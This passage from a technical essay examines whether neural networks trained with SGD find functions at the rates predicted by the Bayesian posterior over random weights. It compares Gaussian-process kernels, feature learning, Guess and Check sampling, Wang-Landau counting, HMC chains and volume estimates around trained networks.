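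In the main MNIST experiment, the Gaussian process made slightly fewer errors than SGD, so the premise is wrong there. Earlier studies cited by Mingard and colleagues also found that the two had relatively similar accuracy on CIFAR-10. Where the Gaussian process does somewhat worse, it can still explain most of a network's success, but not the gap in accuracy.

One participant in the 2021 exchange, apparently Valle Pérez, knew of no evidence that SGD-trained networks consistently beat matching NNGPs by a significant margin across a wide range of tasks, but considered the question open for more complex data. The same participant cited a 2020 comparison of finite and infinite networks by Lee and colleagues as evidence that the NNGP beats the NTK more often than the reverse. Larger datasets are hard to test because of the computation required. The kernel matrix for ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs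 would have about 1.6 trillion entries.

Theory gives a clearer picture for some artificial tasks. A parity function looks at $k$ of the $d$ bits in its input and reports whether the number of ones among them is odd or even. A small network can compute it. But the kernel of a fully connected network treats all input positions alike, so before seeing any labels it has no reason to prefer one choice of $k$ bits to another. Its prediction after $m$ examples is a weighted sum of only $m$ functions, while the possible parities are all uncorrelated with one another. On average, the prediction can therefore capture at most a fraction

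$$\frac{m}{\binom{d}{k}}$$

of the target's variance. With 30 bits, of which five matter, there are 142,506 possible parities, so 10,000 examples capture at most 7%. A wider network wouldn't help, because the kernel already describes an infinitely wide one.

Parity functions also show that random networks do not favour every simple function. The critic distinguished the claim that every function with a large volume is simple from the claim that every simple function has a large volume, and Mingard agreed that the research supports only the first. The identity function, which returns its input unchanged, is simple but has a small volume, and Mingard suggested that this may be why networks struggle to learn it.

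Experiments show a similar gap on tasks that SGD can learn. *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks* (Göring, London and colleagues, 2025) compared trained networks with their own NTKs as the training set grew. One task used staircase functions such as $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$, where each term adds a variable to the one before. Another used functions that depend on only a few directions in the input space. On both tasks, the network's error fell below the kernel's by orders of magnitude once the training set passed roughly 1,000 examples. On CIFAR-10, the kernel performed about as well as a convolutional network until the training set reached about 10,000 examples.

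These experiments used the NTK rather than the NNGP, but both are fixed kernels, and the parity argument applies to both. The results are hard to reconcile with the idea that learning features only reduces the width a network needs. The infinitely wide network has all the random features it could use, but it generalises far worse on the staircase functions. The 2025 paper, which Mingard co-authored, attributes the networks' advantage to feature learning.

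However, more feature learning doesn't always mean better generalisation. Göring and colleagues measured how much a network's kernel changed during training. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the amount of change did not distinguish training on correct labels from training on shuffled ones. On staircase functions it did, but rescaling the network's output removed the distinction and left the test error largely unchanged. *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting* reports that an intermediate strength of feature learning works best when training stops at a chosen training loss.

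*Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks* reports that feature learning can make fully connected networks worse at classifying images. Training tends to make such a network rely on a sparse set of features, which is a disadvantage when the correct answer changes little along some directions of the input. The main MNIST experiment also used a fully connected network on images, so a Gaussian process might lose nothing there by not learning features. The experiment is therefore a poor test of whether that limitation matters.

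Mingard, Rees and colleagues accept that infinitely wide networks can't learn features, that finite Bayesian networks can, and that the difference can be important in practice. They still think feature learning is unlikely to explain why networks generalise at all, because kernel methods, which don't learn features, could also fit the data with functions that generalise badly, but usually don't. This seems right for standard image datasets. But on a staircase function, the network's error can be orders of magnitude lower than the kernel's, so it makes little sense to call feature learning a second-order effect there.

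### Double descent and the edge of the fitting region

Reviewers in an AI alignment newsletter broadly accepted the MNIST study's main conclusion but doubted that the Gaussian process represents real networks well. A co-author replied that researchers had already used Gaussian processes successfully for much larger architectures, including ResNet-50. But tests of this kind usually concern a network's accuracy, not how often each function appears.

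The reviewers also argued that SGD can't be literally equivalent to random sampling, because SGD shows double descent, which they didn't expect from random sampling. In double descent, a network's test error falls as the network grows, rises to a peak when it has about as many weights as training examples, and then falls again. Mingard, Rees and colleagues note that researchers have observed double descent in NNGPs as well, so the peak isn't unique to SGD. The objection also matters little for the MNIST comparison, where the network had nearly two million weights for 10,000 examples, far beyond the peak.

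Another worry was that SGD usually stops at the edge of the region that fits S, while random sampling draws from all of it. This matters less in high dimensions, because nearly all the volume lies close to the edge. In a 1,000-dimensional ball, more than 99.99% of the volume lies in the outermost 1% of the radius. The study's author added that overtraining, which lets SGD move further into the region, made little difference to the probabilities. But SGD and random sampling could both end near the edge and still favour different parts of it.

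### Bayesian networks that do learn features

The lack of feature learning comes from the way the standard limit scales the output, not from Bayesian inference. In the earlier calculation, each unit's contribution had variance $1/N$. Suppose instead that each contribution has variance 1 and the output is their average. If we condition on an output of 1, the mean of each contribution moves from 0 to 1, a full standard deviation, however wide the network is. The data now change individual units, including the weights inside them.

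Greg Yang developed an infinite-width limit of SGD in which networks learn features. The critic, who took much of the case against Gaussian processes from Yang's work, reported that this limit outperformed both finite networks and the standard kernels. But the limit was so hard to compute that Yang could test it only on networks with very few layers or linear units, and its scaling differed from the one used in practice.

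Vaintrob and Hänni (2026), in *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks*, study a Bayesian version, which involves no SGD. They measure how hard a target function is by how rarely random weights come close to it. If $\pi_N(L \le \varepsilon)$ is the prior probability that a network of width $N$ has a mean squared error of at most $\varepsilon$, the "reduced entropy" of the target is the value that

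$$-\frac{1}{N}\log \pi_N(L \le \varepsilon)$$

approaches as the network widens (more exactly, its upper limit). In the example with averaged contributions, the chance of an output of at least 1 is roughly $e^{-N/2}$, which gives a cost of one half per unit.

Vaintrob and Hänni prove that, with fixed depth and yes-or-no inputs, an infinitely wide network of this kind can learn a target from a reasonable number of examples exactly when a reasonably small network can compute it. "Reasonable" means growing no faster than some fixed power of the number of inputs. To show that a small network can compute any learnable target, they select a limited number of units from the infinite network and replace the parts that the data barely affected with fresh random values. The resulting network closely matches the original on every input. To prove the converse, they copy each unit of a small network many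 times with slight variations. This shows that random weights come close to the target often enough for Bayesian inference to find it.

The Bayesian network can learn parities efficiently because small networks can compute them. Vaintrob and Hänni note that the NNGP and NTK, by contrast, need a number of examples that grows faster than any fixed power of the number of inputs. Mingard's contrast between compactness and inductive bias disappears in this setting, because the functions that the Bayesian network learns efficiently are the ones with a compact representation.

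The theorem doesn't establish what SGD finds, and Vaintrob and Hänni don't claim that training reaches their posterior. The theorem also assumes units with bounded outputs, which excludes the ReLU units in the MNIST network, and a different output scaling from the one in those experiments.

Bayesian networks can also learn features under the standard scaling if the training set is large compared with their width. Helias and colleagues recover the NNGP when there are few examples relative to the number of units, and find feature learning when both grow in proportion. The main MNIST experiment had 10,000 examples and 1,024 units per layer, a ratio of almost ten to one. By this standard, the network was well outside the range where we can assume that the NNGP describes even random sampling.

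How much this affects the function counts depends on how the kernel changes. Helias and colleagues explain that in deep linear networks, feature learning acts as if it only multiplied the kernel by a constant. Under the 0-1 likelihood, this would not change the probability of any function. In other networks, the kernel can also change shape, making some pairs of images more alike and others less, and this can alter which images the network misclassifies.

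## What happens when finite networks are sampled directly?

If random weights fit the training data often enough, one can sample the posterior without a Gaussian process. This is infeasible for 10,000 digits, but Mingard and colleagues did it for the small network with seven binary inputs. They drew its weights ten billion times, kept every draw that gave the right output for all 32 training examples, and counted how often each function appeared among those draws. The sampled networks had the same two layers of 40 units as the ones trained with SGD, so the comparison was free of errors from the infinite-width and EP approximations.

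If all functions were equally likely, a random network would fit 32 given outputs once in $2^{32}$ draws, so ten billion draws would yield only two or three networks that fit. The target rules therefore had to be ones that random weights produce fairly often. For example, a rule with a prior probability of one in a million would account for about 10,000 fitting networks by itself. Choosing such rules makes agreement between SGD and the posterior more likely, because the target rule then tends to hold a large share of the posterior, and SGD mainly has to find that one function.

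When finite networks were sampled directly, the frequencies with which SGD found functions correlated with the posterior. With CE loss, SGD found the most probable functions about twice as often as the posterior predicted. This comparison didn't use EP, so errors in the EP approximation can't explain all of SGD's preference for probable functions.

Direct sampling also tests the two Gaussian-process calculations. For the most complex target rules, samples from EP's posterior never contained the same function twice, so EP gave far too little probability to functions that direct sampling found repeatedly. The MSE calculation did reasonably well, and its probabilities correlated both with those from direct sampling and with how often SGD found each function when training on MSE loss. Both calculations start from the same infinitely wide network, so most of EP's underestimate must come from its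 approximation.

EP failed on fairly simple rules. The detailed results cover rules with Lempel-Ziv complexities of 28 and 35, compared with 84 for the randomly chosen rule in the 2018 experiment. Mingard and colleagues therefore suggest that the true match for CE loss on images may be closer than their plots show, but they leave open how large EP's error is on realistic problems.

### Sixteen digits

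In 2022, Chiang and colleagues applied the same procedure, which they called Guess and Check, to images and reported that randomly sampled networks generalised about as well as trained ones. Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* and attributed the similarity to how SGD had been set up.

Their training set contained 16 MNIST images of zeros and sevens. With each method, they collected 2,000 copies of LeNet, a small convolutional network, that classified all 16 images correctly.

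| Method | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random weights that fit | 82.8% |
| SGD, initial weights spread evenly between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| SGD, standard initialisation | 96.3% |

Chiang and colleagues had used the initialisation in the second row. Its large weights produce large outputs, so the loss becomes tiny as soon as the network classifies every training image correctly. The gradients then almost vanish, and SGD stops while the boundary between the classes still runs close to some of the images. With smaller initial weights, SGD keeps moving the boundary away from the images.

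The prior can't explain the jump from 83.6% to 96.3%. In this kind of ReLU network, multiplying all the weights in a layer by a positive constant changes the size of the outputs but not the labels. Random weights between −1 and 1 therefore give exactly the same posterior over functions as random weights between −0.2 and 0.2. When SGD starts from these different ranges, it finds functions at very different rates, so a single posterior can't match them all.

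Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, found a similar sensitivity on CIFAR-10. They trained a nine-layer network using SGD with a low learning rate and varied only the scale of the initial weights. Test accuracy ranged from 58.6% to 85.0%, although every network fitted more than 99.5% of the training data. The networks used batch normalisation, which largely cancels the scale of the weights, so changing it should hardly affect what a random network computes. With Adam, the accuracies differed by only 4.3 points. A well-tuned version of SGD, with a higher learning rate and a penalty on large weights, eliminated the difference. How closely training follows the prior may therefore depend on all the training settings. Mingard and colleagues tested only one initialisation scale for each network.

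Training for 60 epochs also gave SGD time to move the boundary, time it mostly lacked in the 2021 experiments. To check how much this mattered, Peleg and Hein looked at networks after a single epoch, when the boundaries of SGD's networks were about as close to the training images as those of random networks. Among networks with similar boundary distances, the SGD-trained ones were still more accurate on average. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from random networks that already fitted the data, and further training improved nearly all of them.

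Some of the gap may come from the choice of posterior. Guess and Check uses the 0-1 likelihood, which only requires each training output to have the right sign. In the earlier example with one training point, the MSE posterior was right more often with the same prior, because it requires the training output to be close to its target. A Bayesian sampler that required a similar margin on the 16 digits might come closer to SGD, but the results after one epoch suggest that it wouldn't close the gap completely.

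Peleg and Hein then varied the network's width and depth. Widening the network made SGD-trained networks more accurate but barely changed how accurate random networks were or how often they fitted the data. Adding layers made random networks less accurate, while SGD-trained networks either got worse too or stayed the same. Peleg and Hein conclude that the benefit of width comes from SGD and that the harm from depth comes from the architecture.

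They object that the 2021 comparison relies on infinite width, so it doesn't apply to practical networks. Their own results weaken this objection, at least for tiny training sets. If random networks behave much the same at every width tested, an infinitely wide network may describe them well. But the results also raise a different problem, because SGD's accuracy moved further from that of random networks as the networks widened, when one might expect SGD to approach the posterior.

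These experiments measure average accuracy, not how often each function appears. A gap in accuracy proves that the function frequencies differ, because the average is calculated from them, but it sets only a minimum on the difference. With a gap of 13.5 points, at least 13.5% of the probability must lie on different functions, but the figure could be close to 100%. If the accuracies were equal, the frequencies could still differ by any amount.

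### From 30 images to 600

Guess and Check becomes too slow beyond a few dozen images. Peleg and Hein stopped at 32 for MNIST and 24 for CIFAR-10. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, reached 600 images and used all ten classes. There are $10^{600}$ ways to label such a training set, so they needed a method that doesn't rely on random guessing.

They restricted every weight to −1 or +1, which makes the number of possible networks finite, though enormous: about $2^{76{,}000}$ for their smallest architecture. They then estimated $g(A,Q)$, the number of networks with training accuracy $A$ and test accuracy $Q$. For this they used the Wang-Landau algorithm, which physicists developed to count the states of a system at each energy:

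1. Start with a random network and the same estimate of $g$ for every combination of accuracies.
2. Flip a few weights, typically between three and nine, and measure the new accuracies $A'$ and $Q'$.
3. Accept the change with probability $\min(1,\, g(A,Q)/g(A',Q'))$. The walk always accepts a move to a combination that it currently considers rarer, and often refuses a move to a more common one.
4. Multiply the estimate for the current combination by a factor $f$ greater than 1, which makes the walk less likely to return there.
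5. Once the walk has visited all the combinations about equally often, replace $f$ with its square root. Continue until $f$ is almost exactly 1.

The walk can spread evenly only if its estimates of the relative sizes of the counts are about right. Pakman and colleagues ran several walks in parallel, each covering part of the range. The longest calculation took 645 hours.

Among the networks that fit all the training images, the number with a given test accuracy falls very steeply on both sides of the most common accuracy. A network chosen at random from this group would therefore almost certainly have close to the most common accuracy, and Pakman and colleagues compared that accuracy with the accuracy of trained networks. Each cell in this table gives the results for 30, 300 and 600 training images, and the last two columns show how many percentage points more accurate the trained networks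 were.

| Dataset and network | Random sampling (%) | Lead of full-batch training | Lead of mini-batch training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5 / 66.6 / 75.0 | 30.2 / 16.6 / 13.5 | 27.4 / 11.7 / 6.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 / 70.5 / 72.9 | 25.7 / 8.3 / 12.6 | 16.7 / 6.5 / 7.1 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9 / 68.7 / 77.1 | 28.6 / 15.4 / 11.9 | 27.1 / 14.9 / 10.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7 / 62.1 / 67.3 | 27.1 / 14.4 / 9.1 | 24.6 / 7.3 / 8.4 |
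| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4 / 61.5 / 65.6 | 21.2 / 11.3 / 5.4 | 17.5 / 6.1 / 6.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4 / 62.0 / 68.1 | 27.8 / 15.5 / 11.5 | 25.6 / 14.9 / 11.7 |

Gradient training's lead was much smaller with 600 images than with 30 in all twelve comparisons, but in four of them it grew between 300 and 600 images. Three of these increases were about one point or less and may be noise, since the accuracy of the trained networks typically varied by several points. The fourth was 4.3 points, for full-batch training of the deeper network on MNIST.

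A lead in percentage points tends to shrink as both methods improve, so the ratio of their errors is also useful. Random sampling of the base network made 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch training with 30 MNIST images, and 2.2 times as many with 600. The ratio also rose for the other two networks on MNIST, but it fell for all three on Fashion-MNIST. On MNIST, therefore, the advantage of full-batch training shrinks in percentage points but grows as a ratio.

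Full-batch training has no batch noise, yet it beat mini-batch training in 16 of the 18 settings. Whatever puts gradient training ahead of random sampling here, it isn't the randomness of SGD. (Both versions used Adam, together with a technique for training binary weights, so neither was plain SGD.)

The trend fits the 2021 finding that training and the posterior agree more closely as the MNIST training set grows from 1,000 to 20,000 images. By 10,000 images, the Gaussian process was slightly more accurate than SGD. The two studies can't safely be combined into a single curve, with a large advantage for gradient training at 30 images that vanishes by 10,000, because one measures accuracy and the other function frequencies. Pakman and colleagues also stress that binary networks differ from ordinary ones. In their experiments, for instance, wider random networks were generally more accurate,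 while Peleg and Hein found almost no effect of width on random networks.

### Where random networks beat trained ones

Some studies have found that typical networks that fit the training data generalise better than trained ones. They describe the volume of weight space with a given property by its logarithm, the entropy. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, used the Wang-Landau algorithm on a small network that classified points in a spiral dataset. Typical networks with zero training error had very high test accuracy, which increased with depth, whereas the random networks in Peleg and Hein's experiments did worse as depth increased.

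Yang, Zhang and colleagues extended the approach to four tasks in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (2025), using algorithms from molecular simulation that can handle continuous weights. They mapped how much of weight space corresponds to each combination of training loss and test performance. At low training loss, the most common networks generally had better test performance than those found by SGD and similar methods. They call this the high-entropy advantage. According to the journal version (2026), the advantage is larger in narrower networks, and Pakman and colleagues note that in one of the examples it disappears once the network is wide enough.

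This supports the idea that an architecture can generalise well without help from SGD, but not the stronger claim that SGD finds each function as often as the posterior predicts. If random sampling and SGD differ in accuracy, they must find some functions at different rates, even when random sampling is the more accurate of the two.

Peleg and Hein found an advantage for SGD, while Yang and colleagues found one for random networks. Pakman and colleagues think the amount of data explains the difference. Their own experiments show that the amount of data matters, but the two earlier studies also differ in other ways. Peleg and Hein accepted any network that labelled the training images correctly, even by a small margin. Yang and colleagues looked at networks with low training loss, which usually means the outputs are far from the decision boundary. They also limited the weights to a fixed range.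 With CE loss, a wider range lets a network reduce its loss by scaling up its outputs, so the range can affect which networks count as typical.

### Sampling the posterior of larger networks

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) can sample much larger networks. It treats the weights as the position of a ball on a landscape where the most probable weights lie lowest. HMC gives the ball a random push, follows its path for a while, records where it ends up and repeats. If it runs for long enough, it visits each region of weight space in proportion to that region's posterior probability.

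In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), Izmailov and colleagues used hundreds of Google's TPU chips to run several such chains for networks that classify CIFAR-10 photographs and film reviews. They compared the results with deep ensembles, whose separately trained members are in effect a small sample from the optimiser's distribution. The ensembles generalised well, but their predicted probabilities differed from those of the HMC samples. This difference is the study's most relevant result for the function counts, because different probabilities for single images would usually lead to different function frequencies.

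The HMC samples also generalised surprisingly badly under domain shift, when the test data differ systematically from the training data. One critic takes the study to show that Bayesian sampling generalises worse than SGD overall. This overstates the result, since the weakness that Izmailov and colleagues report concerns domain shift. The critic also suspects that the chains didn't cover the posterior properly, which is a more serious concern.

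Izmailov and colleagues tested their chains by comparing the variation between them with the variation within each one. A ratio close to 1 means the chains agree. For the networks' predictions, the ratio was below 1.1 in about 91% of cases on CIFAR-10 and 98% on film reviews. Most individual weights also passed, but some had very large ratios, so the chains were exploring different parts of weight space. The critic argues that the chains may have jumped between regions too easily and spent too much time in small ones, where one would expect functions that generalise badly.

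Poor mixing of the weights doesn't have to distort the function frequencies. If two hidden units in the same layer swap all their weights, the network still computes the same function. Two chains can stay forever in separate regions that differ only by such a swap and still sample every function at the same rate. But chains whose predictions agree can still be wrong, because all of them could be missing the same large region. The study is therefore suggestive evidence that training and the posterior differ, but it can't settle by how much.

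The critic's other reason for doubt is that no method should beat Bayesian inference. That is true on average if the prior is correct, but nobody has shown that random Gaussian weights are the correct prior for photographs, especially not for photographs from a different source than the training set. Mingard and colleagues mention a 2020 study by Wenzel and colleagues that used Monte Carlo sampling on finite networks and found larger differences from SGD than the Gaussian-process comparisons did.

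### The volume around a trained network

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, start from one trained network and estimate, without sampling the posterior, how much of the surrounding weight space gives almost the same behaviour. From the trained weights, they move in a random direction until the network's predictions have changed by a set small amount, and record the distance $r$. For a network with $n$ weights, the volume of the neighbourhood is proportional to the average of $r^n$ over all directions.

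They applied this to Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights. They estimated that the probability of weights drawn from its initialisation distribution landing in the neighbourhood of the trained model is about one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$, which is too small to measure with Guess and Check.

The power $n$ makes the estimate unstable. In an image classifier with 3.4 million weights that Scherlis and Belrose also studied, a direction that allows 1% more movement counts about $10^{14{,}700}$ times as much as an ordinary one. A few unusually flat directions therefore supply almost all of the volume, and a random sample nearly always misses them. Scherlis and Belrose steer their samples towards flat directions using statistics that Adam collects during training, which raises the estimates. Because the method almost never overestimates, the higher estimates are more accurate,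 but it is still unclear how close they are to the true volumes.

One test of whether good generalisation goes with large volume used a second copy of the image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10 with an extra loss term that rewarded poor performance on a separate set of images. This "poisoned" network still fitted the training data but generalised worse. Its neighbourhood was the larger of the two for much of training and became the smaller around step 30,000, when its losses on the separate "poison" images and on ordinary held-out images also moved far apart. This fits the view that functions which generalise well take up more of weight space. It doesn't show how often ordinary training finds either kind of function, because the extra term pushed the second network towards a bad one.

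Scherlis and Belrose think real training probably does not sample from the Bayesian posterior. In a valley that is steep in some directions and shallow in others, gradient descent shrinks the differences between starting points much faster along the steep directions, so the resulting spread of weights generally has a different shape from the posterior. They find a weaker version more plausible, in which training reaches each low-loss region with a probability proportional to the prior volume of the neighbourhood around it, however the weights are spread inside. That would explain the MNIST counts if all the weights in a region gave the same labels to the 100 test images. But their experiments measure only the volumes, not how often training reaches each region, so the weaker version is also untested.
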